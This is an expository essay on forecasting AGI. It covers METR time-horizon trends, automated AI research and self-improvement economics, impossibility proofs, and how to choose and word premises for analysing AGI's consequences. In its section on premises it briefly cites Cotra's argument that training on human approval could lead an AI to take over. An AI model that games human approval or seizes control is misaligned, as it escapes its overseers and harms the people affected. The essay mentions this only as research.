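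He also imagined AI doing whatever people can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. METR, which tests AI systems, now measures something similar, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025, and had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Going from 214 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes between five and six doublings. At that rate, they would take about 16 months, so models would manage month-long tasks around the end of 2026. METR would struggle to confirm this, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

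The assumption that growth will continue is better supported for some quantities than for others. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power are useful for prediction, because they follow from the economics of hardware and from large investments by people who stand to lose money. But shortages of electricity or capital could slow growth in computing power. The choice of period also matters. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and someone who extends that trend will expect more of the same. Over the whole of economic history, however, growth has mostly accelerated. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes a projection based on this longer record that leads to explosive growth by some time between 2043 and 2065.

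Even if the growth continues, someone still has to say what level amounts to AGI. We know that water boils at 212°F, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold of computing power for AGI. Completing month-long tasks would not show that a system is AGI either, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and a system could do well on them while remaining poor at learning a new job.

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel identified what he called the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating a limited early success as evidence that the whole project will succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the same complaint about AI for decades. Someone who climbs a taller tree every day makes measurable progress toward the Moon but will never reach it that way. The history of AI gives the complaint some support. *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, a review that Karnofsky quotes,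 finds that hype about AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, although later accounts often exaggerate it. The review's author guesses, without much confidence, that Dreyfus's criticism would have seemed persuasive at the time.

A defender of trends can answer that we know why climbing trees fails: trees stop growing, and there is no air or wood beyond them. Critics of AI have rarely been able to say so exactly where progress must stop, and every stage that systems pass rules out a barrier at that stage. Suppose that the way to AGI has ten stages. There is a 50% chance of a barrier somewhere, and if there is one, it is equally likely to be at any of the ten. After systems have passed seven stages, the probability that a barrier lies ahead is

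(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

so success really has made a barrier less likely. But the calculation assumes that the number of stages is ten, and Bar-Hillel's point was that optimists do not know how far they have to go. If the only plausible place for a barrier is the last stage, passing the first seven leaves the probability at 50%. Which assumption is better depends on what the missing abilities are like. If continual learning is more of the same kind of work that produced better mathematics, the trend is good evidence that laboratories will get there. If it requires a different kind of system, the trend may be a very good record of climbing.

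### Leaving the steps to AI

Perhaps people do not need to find the remaining steps, because AI will find them. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

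Good's argument cannot explain how to reach AGI, because his machine is already well past it. To fill that gap, the argument needs a machine that comes earlier:

1. Researchers can build an AI system that is good at AI research before they can build AGI.
2. Such a system can find whatever steps are still missing.
3. It can find them fast enough to matter.

OpenAI's plans follow this version. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it already had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. They also had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on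 the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Anthropic reported in the same month that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is striking even if the exact figures are wrong, but they need some care because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, people supervised the work, and the company benefits from appearing to be ahead. The share of the work that Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

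Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out how much speed would be enough. They are economists, and they model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. This requires, in simplified form, that

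(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research is about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. For the product to exceed 1, the middle factor must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

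Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. This makes the product about 0.6, so AI speeds up research but does not yet sustain the acceleration by itself. They add that the gain has been growing, which fits Anthropic's figures, and that AI could pass the threshold soon.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and his co-authors also cite an estimate that algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, counting all stages of development. Using that figure in the formula and changing nothing else raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated gain. But OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are growing faster than threefold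 as a result, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and his co-authors call the calibration very rough, and their data cannot rule out either answer.

A loop that falls short of the threshold might still be enough to find the missing steps, since companies keep adding researchers and chips. Passing the threshold might not be enough, because AI could become much better at one part of the work while the other parts limit progress. Suppose that training a system requires two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI finds ever better algorithms for only one of them. The total falls from 100 units towards 50 but can't go below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. They also distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help with AI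 research, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow abilities could improve quickly even if broad ones don't.

The main weakness of this argument, when applied to AGI, is that a missing step such as continual learning probably requires open-ended research rather than a faster run of an existing program. In open-ended research, somebody has to decide what to try and recognise whether the result is any good. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

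The result rests on only two cases, and newer models have appeared since. The original authors may also have been unusually strict in judging work on their own subject. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's account of its intern, in which people choose the questions. Present systems can do much of the labour of AI research, but the evidence that they can supply the missing ideas is still weak.

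Even an excellent automated researcher might not succeed, since very able human scientists have worked for decades on problems they did not solve. Delegating the steps to such a researcher replaces an unknown list with one item, "build a good enough researcher", and people who find this persuasive should say how good is good enough. If it must be as good as the best human scientists at everything research involves, then the system that was supposed to lead to AGI would itself be very close to AGI.

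### Predicting the endpoint and not the path

It can be easier to predict where a process will end than how it will get there. Yudkowsky and Soares use the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" for this distinction in *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, they treat the date of a new technology as a hard call. They think it is much easier to predict that people will eventually build something that they badly want and that physics allows.

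Two everyday analogies make this kind of argument attractive. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule when an ice cube goes into hot water, but everyone knows that the ice will melt. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, because that would take a grandmaster's skill, but she can predict that she will lose. Similarly, Karnofsky notes that astronomers expect the Sun to burn out, although nothing on Earth is getting darker.

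These predictions are reliable for reasons that do not all apply to AGI. Ice melts because nearly every way the molecules could move leads to water, and physicists have a well-tested theory that explains why. The grandmaster has a long record against weaker players. Nobody has a theory that implies AGI will be built, or a record of other civilisations trying to build it.

The nearest thing this kind of argument has to a track record is the history of other technologies. People foresaw flight, nuclear weapons and travel to the Moon long before they happened, and sceptics who objected that these things had never been done were wrong to doubt them. But famous predictions are mostly the ones that came true. A proper record would list the technologies that seemed physically possible and desirable at some date and count how many arrived. The list would include fusion power, as well as many inventions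 whose predictions have been forgotten.

A better reason for confidence would be that many routes lead to AGI. If there were five independent routes and each had only a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%

and a forecaster would not need to know which. Independence makes all the difference here. If all five routes needed the same missing ability, such as a way of learning continually, and researchers had a 50% chance of finding it, the total could not be higher than 50%. Larger language models, world models trained on video and hybrids with symbolic logic look like separate routes, but they could share such a gap.

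Unlike the melting of ice, AGI also depends on human choices, because laboratories have to keep spending money and governments have to let them. That is why Karnofsky attached a condition about continued advances to the word "inevitable". Someone who drops the condition is predicting political decisions as well as engineering progress.

A final problem is that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of catastrophe as unfalsifiable, and the same criticism applies to "AGI will arrive eventually". The criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute either prediction, since an undated prediction can be true. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer didn't beat the reigning champion until 1997. Simon was right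 about the outcome, but that would have been little help to anyone who had planned around his date, which was thirty years too early.

### Can anyone predict an invention?

If AGI needs new ideas, an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper implies that nobody can foresee them. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know. Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge.

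To predict an invention in detail, one has to describe it. A full enough description of a new idea already contains the idea, so the invention no longer lies in the future. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented it.

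This argument is sound within limits, and it explains why nobody can write out the missing steps if they involve new concepts. Anyone who could describe how a machine will learn continually would already have made that breakthrough. It is therefore unreasonable to demand a complete list of steps before discussing AGI, since the same demand would have ruled out discussing major inventions before they were made.

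But people can still predict a good deal. The man in the story could have predicted that someone would find a way to move heavy loads with less effort. That describes what the invention does without saying how it works, and most definitions of AGI do the same. The argument also does not apply to steps that need no new concept, such as building a larger data centre.

People can also sometimes predict that a series of discoveries will be made without knowing what each one will be. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Nobody in 2019 could have listed the improvements responsible, but someone could have predicted that researchers would keep finding them, and even guessed at the rate. Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments would occur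 under certain conditions, and his argument does not rule out such conditional claims.

A forecast made this way is less detailed. A forecaster who predicts only that some machine will match people across most cognitive tasks cannot infer from that what the machine will cost to run or how many companies will be able to build it, because both depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

### Claims that AGI is mathematically impossible

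A proof that no feasible method leads to AGI would defeat all four arguments, leaving only the claim that physics permits AGI. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). Guerzhoy quotes and disputes their theorem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024).

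In their proof, van Rooij and her co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with what people do in them. She must find a program, within a fixed length limit, that responds as people do noticeably more often than chance. They call this problem "AI-by-Learning" and argue that it is intractable, meaning roughly that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish.

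They show this by a reduction, a standard technique for proving that a problem is hard by showing that a solution to it would also solve another problem known to be hard. In the known problem, one is given examples of inputs and outputs and must decide whether some short program predicts every output perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for learning human behaviour, the argument goes, one could solve the known problem by giving her method these examples and checking whether it found a pattern. Since no efficient method for the known problem should exist, she cannot have an efficient method for learning human behaviour.

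Guerzhoy objects that the examples change during the proof. At the start they come from human behaviour, which is full of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regular patterns of light and shade. By the end they can come from almost any source that a computer could sample efficiently, including a code designed to be unbreakable. Dr. Ingenia's method might work well on people and fail on codes. The proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

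He supports this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels on a standard collection of photographs", which is possible because the mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being human. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but computers have been doing so since 2012. It would also show that no computer could learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

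To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular pattern is too hard to learn. They would also have to account for the built-in biases that suit every learning system to some patterns more than others. For example, the networks that first succeeded with photographs had a design well suited to images. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Even a repaired proof would mainly concern machines that imitate people from examples, and a system can match human performance without imitation, as chess programs do.

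Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion from different premises. They hold that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that the models needed to act intelligently in open-ended environments cannot be built. Such environments are "non-ergodic", meaning that past averages may not reliably predict the future.

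Landgrebe and Smith reject two common replies. One appeals to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical process, including a brain. The other appeals to theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function. They are right to doubt the second reply, whatever one thinks of their conclusion, because the theorems show that a suitable network exists but not that any training method will find it. They also distrust rising benchmark scores, because developers can train for the tests.

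Brains cope with open-ended environments without a complete mathematical model of themselves or of the world, which is a difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith's view. If a brain can do this, a machine might too, and its builders might not need such a model either. Engineers already train networks whose inner workings they cannot write down as a theory. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that brains cope because of something no trained machine could have, and a general argument about the limits of models does not show this.

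## Choosing and wording the premise to assume

Nobody has shown that AGI is coming or that it is impossible, so an analyst studying its consequences has to start from an assumption. "Suppose that we get AGI" is rarely specific enough, because most practical questions also depend on who has the system, what it costs to run, when it appears or what else has changed by then.

Writers choose among four kinds of premise, and often combine them:

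- An *existence* premise supposes that a system with certain abilities exists, however anyone built it.
- A *route* premise supposes that somebody builds it in a stated way, such as by training larger versions of today's models.
- A *date* premise supposes that it exists by a certain year.
- A *background* premise supposes that the rest of the world stays much as it is, or changes in some stated way.

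### What an extra detail costs

Each detail added to a premise gives the analyst more to reason from, but the premise then covers fewer of the ways things could go. Suppose that, of the 5 evenings out of 100 on which Maria's last train failed to run, a strike stopped it on three and snow on the other two. She took a taxi on all three strike evenings but on only one of the snowy ones. Someone who assumes only that the train fails can say that she is 80% likely to take a taxi. Someone who assumes that snow stops the train can say that the roads will be slow, that she will need boots, and that a taxi is only 50% likely. But that analysis is no help when there is a strike, which is the more common case.

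The same holds for any two statements A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If A is "AGI exists by 2040" and B is "it descends from today's language models", A and B together cannot be more likely than A alone. Anything that follows with certainty from A also follows from A and B. But adding B can change how likely other conclusions are, just as the snow cut the chance of a taxi from 80% to 50%. An analyst who adds a detail therefore has to recheck any conclusions that were only likely.

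In *45*, an episode of his podcast on AI safety, Filan described the trade-off to Samuel Albanie, who helped write Google DeepMind's safety plan. The more specific an assumption is, Filan said, "the harder it will be to believe", but the more research it will justify. The right amount of detail depends on the job. An engineer who designs safety tests needs to assume a particular route to AGI, because she can't design a test for a machine she knows nothing about. An economist who studies wages may need to know only what the machine can do and what it costs.

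### Premises that analysts have used

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who worked on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a route premise when he asked what would happen if developers built "prosaic" AGI, which would require no fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. He claimed only that this was conceivable, but he gave it priority because nobody knew how to align such a system and building it would not necessarily teach anyone how. If AGI instead needed a deep new theory of intelligence, that theory might also help with alignment.

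Christiano granted that work on prosaic AGI would matter less if prosaic AGI never came. One reader replied that a group of researchers should split up to work on several possibilities, not just the most likely one. That is good advice for a whole field, but it doesn't count against the premise, since each part of the group still has to assume something definite.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra assumed a training method she called "human feedback on diverse tasks". A developer trains one powerful neural network to master many hard tasks, from software development and novel-writing to games and forecasting. People judge its behavior, and training reinforces what they approve of. She chose this method because it was the most straightforward one she could imagine succeeding with very little innovation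 in technique.

The extra detail let Cotra ask what a system would learn if it were rewarded for winning people's approval, a question that is too open to answer if we assume only "prosaic AGI". It also means that the takeover in her title is a prediction about only one path, and someone would have to work through the argument again for a system that learned mainly from tasks marked by computers.

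In the same year, Karnofsky added the background premise that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's. He proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on that assumption. He imagined a company called Magma that has good reason to think it can use Cotra's method to build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can delay for 6 to 24 months to make its system safer without a less careful rival building transformative AI first.

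One of his reasons was that such a world is easier to picture than a distant one, and another was that if transformative AI does come soon, the world will in fact be like that and people will have the least time to think. Cotra made the related point that the sooner transformative AI comes, the more likely it is to come in roughly the way she described. Premises about date, route and background can therefore support one another. Someone who assumes that AGI arrives in 2028 can also assume today's methods and institutions without making the scenario much less likely, but someone who assumes 2060 would need a special reason to think that either had lasted.

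Karnofsky's premises are also in tension with each other. If transformative AI is a year away and daily life still looks much as it does now, the change must be very fast when it comes. He pointed this out and thought it was a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. An analyst who used his premises to study a slow transition would contradict them.

A commenter objected to the name "nearcasting", which Karnofsky adapted from "nowcasting". Nowcasting estimates something like who would win an election held today. Its practitioners have a record of success and learn quickly when they are wrong, and nearcasting has neither advantage. The commenter suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, and admitted that this wasn't perfect either. Karnofsky had already conceded that the feedback would be poor, so the two hardly disagreed about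 the facts. The objection is still fair, because a word ending in "-casting" will sound like a forecast to anyone who hasn't read the explanation.

Genewein and colleagues assume much less about how AGI arrives. They assume that a system exists that performs at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks, and that it is digital. People can copy a digital system together with everything it has learned, pause it, or move it to a faster computer, so one system that can do a job may soon become thousands. This argument doesn't require a specific route to AGI or a date, but it would not hold for an AGI grown from living tissue.

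They then add a premise about trends, and weaken it to test whether their conclusion survives. They estimate that running costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, computing that costs $1 billion today will cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The conclusion does not require the best systems to become more capable. Even if the trend stopped after five years, the cost would already have fallen about a thousandfold. The conclusion is least secure in contests such as cyber-defence, where each side has to keep up with the other and may need the most expensive models.

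Genewein repeated the cost estimate in a November 2026 essay on what comes after AGI, according to IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一*. The Chinese headline gives a millionfold fall in costs, but the condition that the trends continue appears only in the article. A writer can make such an omission less likely by putting the condition in the same sentence as the number.

Sceptical analyses assume a course of development too. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much calmer view than Cotra or Karnofsky. Genewein and colleagues summarise the possibility that AGI could have profound effects that are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions. If we assume effects of this size and pace, regulators would have time to learn, firms could retrain their staff,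 and a government could treat AI as one more influence on productivity.

All of that depends on the pace being right. In this form, the premise is also compatible with AGI existing, so someone could accept both it and Genewein's starting point and expect people to adopt the new systems slowly. Even a budget forecast that never mentions AI rests on the premise that AI will not change growth or employment much before the forecast ends.

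### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, is the fullest published example of how to set out premises. It names five assumptions, gives evidence for each and explains how each affects the plan.

| Assumption | Content | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
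| Current paradigm continuation | Developers keep building leading systems in broadly the present way | Safety methods should suit systems that learn from training |
| No human ceiling | AI keeps improving after it matches the most capable people | People will need AI's help to check what AI does |
| Uncertain timelines | Very capable AI could arrive before 2030 or much later | Safety methods must be ready for use at short notice |
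| Potential for accelerating improvement | AI that does research could speed up its own development | Safety research will need to speed up as well |
| Approximate continuity | General ability rises fairly smoothly with computing, data and research effort | Teams can test their methods as AI improves and correct mistakes |

The assumptions about timelines and acceleration are easier to defend than those about the paradigm and continuity, because they are claims about what might happen rather than what will. On acceleration, for example, Shah and colleagues report estimates of the return to software research, which must exceed 1 for progress to keep speeding up on a fixed stock of computing. The estimate from the best data, on computer chess, is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates in several other fields are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. This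 evidence is too weak to show that acceleration will happen, but it is enough to justify preparing for it.

But a premise about what might happen supports only weaker conclusions. Someone who assumes that very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 can conclude that a company should have safety measures ready by then, but not that anything in particular will happen in 2030.

The continuity assumption shows how much the wording matters. Filan said he misunderstood it at first. Shah and colleagues mean that ability rises smoothly with the resources put in, rather than with time, but "no large jumps" is easily read as meaning slow change. If AI multiplies the amount of research, ability could rise very quickly from one month to the next without violating the assumption. They can also tolerate some surprises, as long as these are not too large, frequent or general. They found only a few cases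 in which a new model went from guessing to scoring more than 90% on a task, and in their two examples training compute had grown about tenfold or more.

The apparent jump on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 30.2% between March and July 2026 does not refute this assumption. It concerns one test, and an outsider would need to know how much more computing and research went into the newer model to judge whether the rise was smooth. Stating the assumption in terms of resources makes it safer, but also harder for anyone outside the company to check.

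### How the paradigm assumption could fail

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: growth in computing and data, the use of learning and search to turn these into ability, and algorithms that use them more efficiently. This definition is very broad, and Albanie told Filan that replacing the transformer would not violate the assumption and that even evolutionary search would fit. Systems that hardly learn at all, such as the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades, would violate it, as would machines made by copying human brains into computers.

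With a definition this broad, LeCun could be right about language models and the assumption could still hold, because a world model trained on huge amounts of video also relies on learning and computing. But the assumption might also hold while parts of the plan need to change. Filan asked about a machine that reasons by the rules of probability and improves with more computing, which might satisfy the assumption. Albanie answered that such a machine would require "pretty heavy revisiting" of parts of the plan, because the plan takes for granted that developers train systems on a signal of good and bad behaviour. Filan thought much of the work on oversight might carry over. Even so, part of the plan seems to rest on a narrower premise than the one it names, and that narrower premise is the load-bearing assumption, the one whose failure would change the plan.

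Shah and colleagues defend the assumption against two objections. The first is that progress under the current paradigm will become very slow before AI can cause severe harm. They reply that growth in computing, data and efficiency has driven progress for decades, can plausibly continue for another five years, and will probably keep producing new capabilities. To support the claim that this growth can continue, they cite a study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who asked whether a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's. At the recent growth rate of fourfold a year, that increase would take between six and seven years. The study considered limits on electricity, chips, data and the speed at which a network can process each batch of data, and found that probably none of them would prevent it.

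Shah and colleagues say they are less sure that the extra resources will bring extra ability. The whole reply depends on that gain, because a vast training run that added no ability would mean progress had hit the wall. But they claim only "meaningful increases" in ability. The researchers in the AAAI survey who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI could accept that claim, and the results of 2026 have supported it so far.

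The other objection is that a new paradigm will replace the present one. They reply that companies have already spent heavily on equipment and skills suited to current methods, that continued progress gives companies little reason to look elsewhere, and that no rival is close. But they acknowledge that a cheaper approach becomes more attractive as leading systems become more expensive, that science has had many changes of paradigm, and that they don't know of every project in the field.

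If progress hit a wall, much of the plan's research would lose its relevance, but so would the danger it was meant to prevent, and the plan would "fail relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm took over, the danger would remain but many of the methods would no longer fit, so the team would have to rethink its whole approach. An analyst choosing a premise can likewise ask, for each way it could be false, whether the problem would go away too.

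This part of the plan has a gap, because one failure could lead to the other. If companies aren't investing in alternatives because progress continues, they would have a reason to start if it stalled. The graceful failure might last only until somebody found a better method, and a safety team that had disbanded in the meantime would be poorly prepared for it.

The defence of the assumption also has a time limit. Shah and colleagues look at evidence up to 2030, and expect to revise their assumptions as they go. Filan suggested a rough way of thinking about longer periods. If the paradigm has lasted 12 years without failing, its chance of failing in any one year may be around 1 in 12. Its chance of lasting another five years would then be

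(11/12)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 65%

and its chance of lasting another twenty would be about 18%. The calculation is crude, since it ignores everything known about chips, money and algorithms, but it shows why a premise that is reasonable for a five-year plan may be a poor one for a pension fund.

### Wording the premise

A usable premise tells readers what to imagine in enough detail that they all imagine the same thing. Most can follow a template like this:

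> For this analysis, assume that by [date], [systems] available to [group] do [share] of [set of tasks] at least as well as [kind of worker], at [cost]. Assume also that [background conditions] hold. The analysis leaves open [the route, and anything else it does not need].

In an invented example, a finance ministry wants a memo on how AI could affect its tax revenue, and the first draft begins, "Assume that AGI arrives in the next few years and transforms office work." Some readers will take "AGI arrives" to mean a single system in a laboratory, while others will picture software on every desk. "The next few years" could end in 2028 or 2035. The worst word is "transforms", because using it means assuming part of what the ministry wants to find out.

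The second draft begins with this instead:

> **Premise A:** By the end of 2030, AI does most computer-based office tasks at or below human cost.

The sentence is short enough to repeat, and the memo explains its terms once.

| Term | Meaning in the memo |
|---|---|
| AI | Systems that any employer in the country can buy or rent |
| does | Can complete the task as well as a competent employee, whether or not employers have handed the work over |
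| computer-based office tasks | Tasks that office staff did entirely at a computer in 2025, as listed by the national statistics office |
| most | Tasks that took up more than half of the hours staff spent on that list in 2025 |
| human cost | Wages and other employment costs for the time the task takes |
| at or below | After adding the cost of people who check and correct the AI's work |

"Most" needs a definition because counting tasks and counting hours can give opposite answers. If AI can do seven of the ten kinds of task in an office, it can do most of the kinds, but those seven might take up only 30% of the hours. The memo fixes the hours at their 2025 level because, if it used current hours, a task that employers had handed over completely would take no human time and drop out of the count. AI's share could then appear to fall as it took over more work.

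The cost of checking can also change the answer. Suppose a clerk who costs $24 an hour spends 15 minutes on an invoice, at a cost of $6. An AI system does it for 50 cents, but someone on the same pay has to spend 10 minutes checking its work, which adds $4. The total is $4.50, which meets the premise. If the check takes 15 minutes, the total is $6.50 and the invoice no longer counts, even though the software's price and quality are the same.

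Two of the definitions that Shah and colleagues cite are useful models for this kind of wording. One counts programs as AGI only if they match any human at practically every kind of mental work and cost no more than a person would. The other is a version of the Turing test with a fixed pass mark. Three judges each interview an AI system and three people, for two hours at a time, and the system passes if at least two judges take it for a human. Premise A has both a cost limit and a fixed pass mark, so in January 2031 a statistician could draw a sample of tasks, have AI attempt them, add up the costs and decide whether the premise had come true.

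Premise A does not mention AGI, because the ministry doesn't need it. A system could do most office tasks without retaining what it learned from one month to the next, and so fall well short of what Hassabis means by AGI. An AGI that cost $1,000 an hour to run would not make Premise A true. So a reader who expects no AGI this century can still take the memo seriously, and she need not care whether the systems turn out to be language models, world models or hybrids.

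Setting a date makes the premise less likely to be true than saying "some day", but it lets the ministry use figures it already has for its debts, population and the age of its workforce. A later date also gives costs more time to fall. If costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed workload, AI that cost 16 times as much as a person at the end of 2028 would match human cost at the end of 2030. If it cost 64 times as much, it would match human cost a year later. Premise A would then be false, but much of the analysis might still apply to 2031.

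As background, the memo assumes that tax law stays as enacted and that population follows the ministry's usual forecast. It lets wages and employment vary, because AI that met Premise A could change both, and holding them fixed would repeat the strain in Karnofsky's scenario. Premise A also doesn't imply that employers will use the systems they can buy, so the memo needs a separate premise about employers' use of AI before it can draw any conclusion about tax revenue.

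## Reasoning from the premise without asserting it

The ministry's economists may doubt Premise A, that by the end of 2030 AI does most computer-based office tasks at or below human cost. They can still reason from it if they keep track of which sentences depend on it.

### Assuming and discharging

Logicians do this with a method called conditional proof. They assume A, use it to derive C, and then assert only "if A, then C". The last step *discharges* the assumption, which means that the conclusion no longer depends on A being true. Maria's flatmate could set out his reasoning like this:

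1. Maria goes home tonight by the last train or by taxi.
2. Assume that the last train does not run.
3. Then Maria goes home by taxi.
4. So if the last train does not run, Maria goes home by taxi.

Lines 2 and 3 form a subproof, a part of the argument that depends on a temporary premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* traces systems of this kind to work that Gentzen and Jaśkowski published in 1934 and describes a notation that marks off each subproof so readers can see where it ends.

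Once the flatmate reaches line 4, he can't go back and use line 3. The textbook *Logic Primer* forbids listing a discharged assumption among the assumptions behind any later line. If he then said that Maria will need money for the fare, he would be treating an imagined taxi ride as real.

He has not discharged line 1, so line 4 still depends on it. On the evening when a colleague drove Maria home, line 1 and the conclusion were both false. He can defend line 1 with evidence or add it to the condition, as in "if the train does not run and nobody offers her a lift". Arguments about AGI tend to have several premises like line 1, and discharging A does not remove them.

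Ordinary prose has no line numbers, but the economists can check any sentence in their memo by adding "but we do not believe it". The check works because it is absurd to assert "It's raining but I don't believe it", an oddity known as Moore's paradox, which *A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* discusses. "Assume that AI does most office tasks" still makes sense with the added words, because an assumption is not an assertion. "Receipts will be 12% lower in 2035" becomes absurd, so they need to put the condition back.

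### Accepting without believing

Philosophers distinguish accepting a statement from believing it. As Soter explains in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, L. Jonathan Cohen defined accepting a statement as adopting a policy of using it as a premise. People can do this at will, but they can't choose their beliefs in the same way, because beliefs respond more or less automatically to evidence. A lawyer may believe that her client is guilty and still accept that he is innocent while she argues his case. She can stop accepting it when she leaves the courtroom, without any change in what she believes.

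Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. In one example, someone planning a construction project must decide whether he can afford to do it all at once. Each contractor can give him only a range of costs, so he plans on the highest figure in each range. If the carpenter quotes $20,000 to $30,000 and the plumber quotes $10,000 to $16,000, he plans on $46,000. If he were betting on the actual total, he might say $38,000.

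Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, doubts that we need a special attitude called acceptance to explain what the planner does. The planner's belief that the highest costs are possible and his wish to stay out of financial trouble are enough. This seems right about the planner, and it suggests that analysts would do well to say why they are using a premise they doubt.

In 1984, Robert Stalnaker used "accept" for any way of treating a statement as true, including supposing and presuming. Bratman used the word more narrowly and did not count mere supposing. The ministry's economists only suppose Premise A, since they can write the memo without anyone acting on it. If the ministry built its budget on A, it would be accepting A in Bratman's sense too, and it would need reasons that are not in the memo.

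### Supposing as news and as intervention

*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2020) treats supposing as "provisional belief revision", in which a person temporarily accepts a statement as true and adjusts her other opinions to fit. How she should adjust them depends on the kind of supposition. Shear (2019) described two kinds in a talk on the same subject. One can ask what to expect on *learning* that the statement is true, or what things would be like if a "local miracle" suddenly *made* it true.

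*Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* quotes an example from the philosopher James Joyce. If we learned that Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, we would conclude that somebody else did, because the play exists. But if something had stopped Shakespeare from writing it, there would probably be no *Hamlet*, because he was a singular genius.

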